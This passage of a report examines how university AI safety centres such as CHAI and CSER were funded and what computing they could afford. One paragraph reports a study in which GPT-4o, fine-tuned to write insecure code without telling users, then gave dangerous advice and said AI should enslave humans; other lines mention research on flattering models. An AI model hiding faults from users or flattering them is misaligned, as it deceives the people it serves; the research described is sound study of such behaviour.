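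FAR.AI was asking for donations when it described its purpose, so it had a reason to stress what universities cannot do, but donors seem to have agreed. FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). CHAI's main grant averaged $2.4 million a year. The figures are not quite comparable because FAR.AI's money also pays for conferences and fellowships and may cover several years.

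### Who paid

| Recipient | Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre | 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years | Founding the centre |
| CHAI | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million over five years | Founding the centre |
| CHAI | November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $0.9 million over two years | Students, postdocs, engineers |
| CHAI | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $12.0 million over five years | Research and student training |
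| CHAI | February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1.1 million | A computing cluster |
| CHAI | After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $0.5 million over two years | Interns |
| CSER | July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1.0 million | General support |
| Leverhulme Centre researchers | July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $0.5 million over two years | A test for language-model agents |

CHAI depended heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grants in the table come to about $20 million, and Open Philanthropy made others in 2017 and early 2019. The largest grant, the 2021 renewal, more than doubled the centre's yearly support. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, describes the renewal's purpose as expanding research and student training on the risks of advanced AI (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial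 Intelligence (2021)*).

Part of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires people and buys equipment for university researchers. In 2019, Open Philanthropy funded machine-learning researchers at CHAI through BERI, which employed them. FHI's Covid-19 project, which needed outside engineers, could have used such an arrangement.

The published purpose of CHAI's main grant does not mention language models, and the donor left the centre free to decide whether to study them. When Open Philanthropy wanted work on language models, it usually paid for particular projects. At Cambridge, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke won a grant through an open call for tests of language-model agents on realistic tasks, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*. Such calls gave researchers a reason to study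 language models, but the Cambridge group had begun doing so by 2021, before it won this grant.

CSER's donors also let it choose its own work. Earlier support from the Future of Life Institute paid for a five-year director's post, which Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). By 2026, well before the five years were up, the centre had a different director. The same grant record describes CSER's work in 2022, including 24 publications on subjects such as extreme climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. CSER had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the forum entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Jaan Tallinn, one of CSER's founders, also helped to found the Future of Life Institute and provides much of the fund's money, so the centre's support came from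 a small, connected group.

### The Alignment Project

Public money on a comparable scale came late. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, opened the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The news site Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main backer, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

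The British programme then grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them, fewer than one in thirteen of all applicants. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of £450,000 each.

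The two Oxford groups could hardly have benefited, since FHI had already closed and GPI closed in the month the programme opened. The announcement describes only three of the 60 winning projects, and none of the three belongs to CHAI or the Cambridge centres. In one, economists at Yale and MIT will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, which resembles Carroll's work at CHAI on preferences that a system can change. Another, at Stanford, concerns the mathematics of training. The programme therefore funded theory in 2026, so a group did not have to give up theory to attract new money.

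This funding may not last. The UK AI Security Institute does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants, according to its *The Alignment Project*.

### What a university can compute

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing power, which other Berkeley researchers can also use, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*. If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, the grant buys about 1.3 million hours, or 49 chips running day and night for three years. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

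1.3 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

That would cover five or six training runs the size of GPT-3's, the largest for a language model in 2020, but only about a fiftieth of a run of 10²⁶ operations. Even a well-funded laboratory therefore could not train a model to rival the leading ones of 2026.

Few questions in alignment require doing that. A researcher who only wants to see how a model answers can pay for each use. Evans's group tested GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA* this way. In the Cambridge study of ADeLe, GPT-4o produced 289,944 ratings. If each rating took 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, the total cost would have been about $2,900 at OpenAI's 2025 prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

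Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models for a fee. In 2025, Evans and colleagues used this service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security faults and did not tell the user about them. The model then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, giving dangerous advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this without seeing GPT-4o's inner workings, but the lack of access made it harder to explain.

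Researchers can study open-weight models more closely because anyone can download them, retrain them or read their internal activity. This access was enough for the Berkeley studies of flattery, user approval and simulated users. Such studies can show that a certain kind of training produces a certain behaviour, but not whether a company's product behaves that way for the same reason.

Only a developer can answer some questions about its own products. Williams and colleagues could simulate users who reward flattery, but only OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's flattery to real users' ratings. Researchers would need many private conversations to learn whether ChatGPT treated vulnerable users differently. Outsiders also cannot test an unreleased model unless the company invites them. People who moved to OpenAI or DeepMind gained a chance to work on these questions that no grant to CHAI could have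 given them.

### Whether scarcity kept the centres on theory

A lack of resources does not seem to explain why CHAI stayed with assistance games. In September 2020, the same month CHAI published plans that left out language models, Hendrycks and others at Berkeley released MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. GPT-3 answered 44% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU became one of the most widely used tests in the field. Hendrycks was a doctoral student listed by CHAI, and the work required exam questions and access to GPT-3, but no large computing cluster.

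Other university researchers studied language models with modest funds. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine-learning research at Cambridge. Per year, this was less than 3% of what CHAI's main grant provided. Open Philanthropy also funded a group of projects on alignment in deep learning, including work by fifteen researchers on human feedback or on truthful and honest AI. All but one were at universities, including Samuel Bowman at New York University and Dan Klein in Russell's department. Hadfield-Menell was another, so a researcher trained at CHAI could do such work at a university once he had his own laboratory.

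CHAI also had enough computing power, at least from 2022. Open Philanthropy paid for a cluster at the centre and for a part-time administrator to run it. It also recommended $1,443,540 over three years for a cluster for Steinhardt's laboratory that CHAI's researchers could use. The older programme did not always need less computing power than work on language models. A laboratory that could train AssistanceZero and the assistants it was compared with could also have fine-tuned a small language model.

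Limited resources do explain some features of CHAI's work on language models, such as its use of small models and, in most cases, simulated users. Larger experiments need a team of engineers as well as chips, and a part-time administrator cannot do the engineers' work. FAR.AI, by contrast, had five technical staff and three operations staff by the end of 2023.

The hiring freeze made the shortage of engineers more serious at FHI, though even there it did not stop Evans's first studies.
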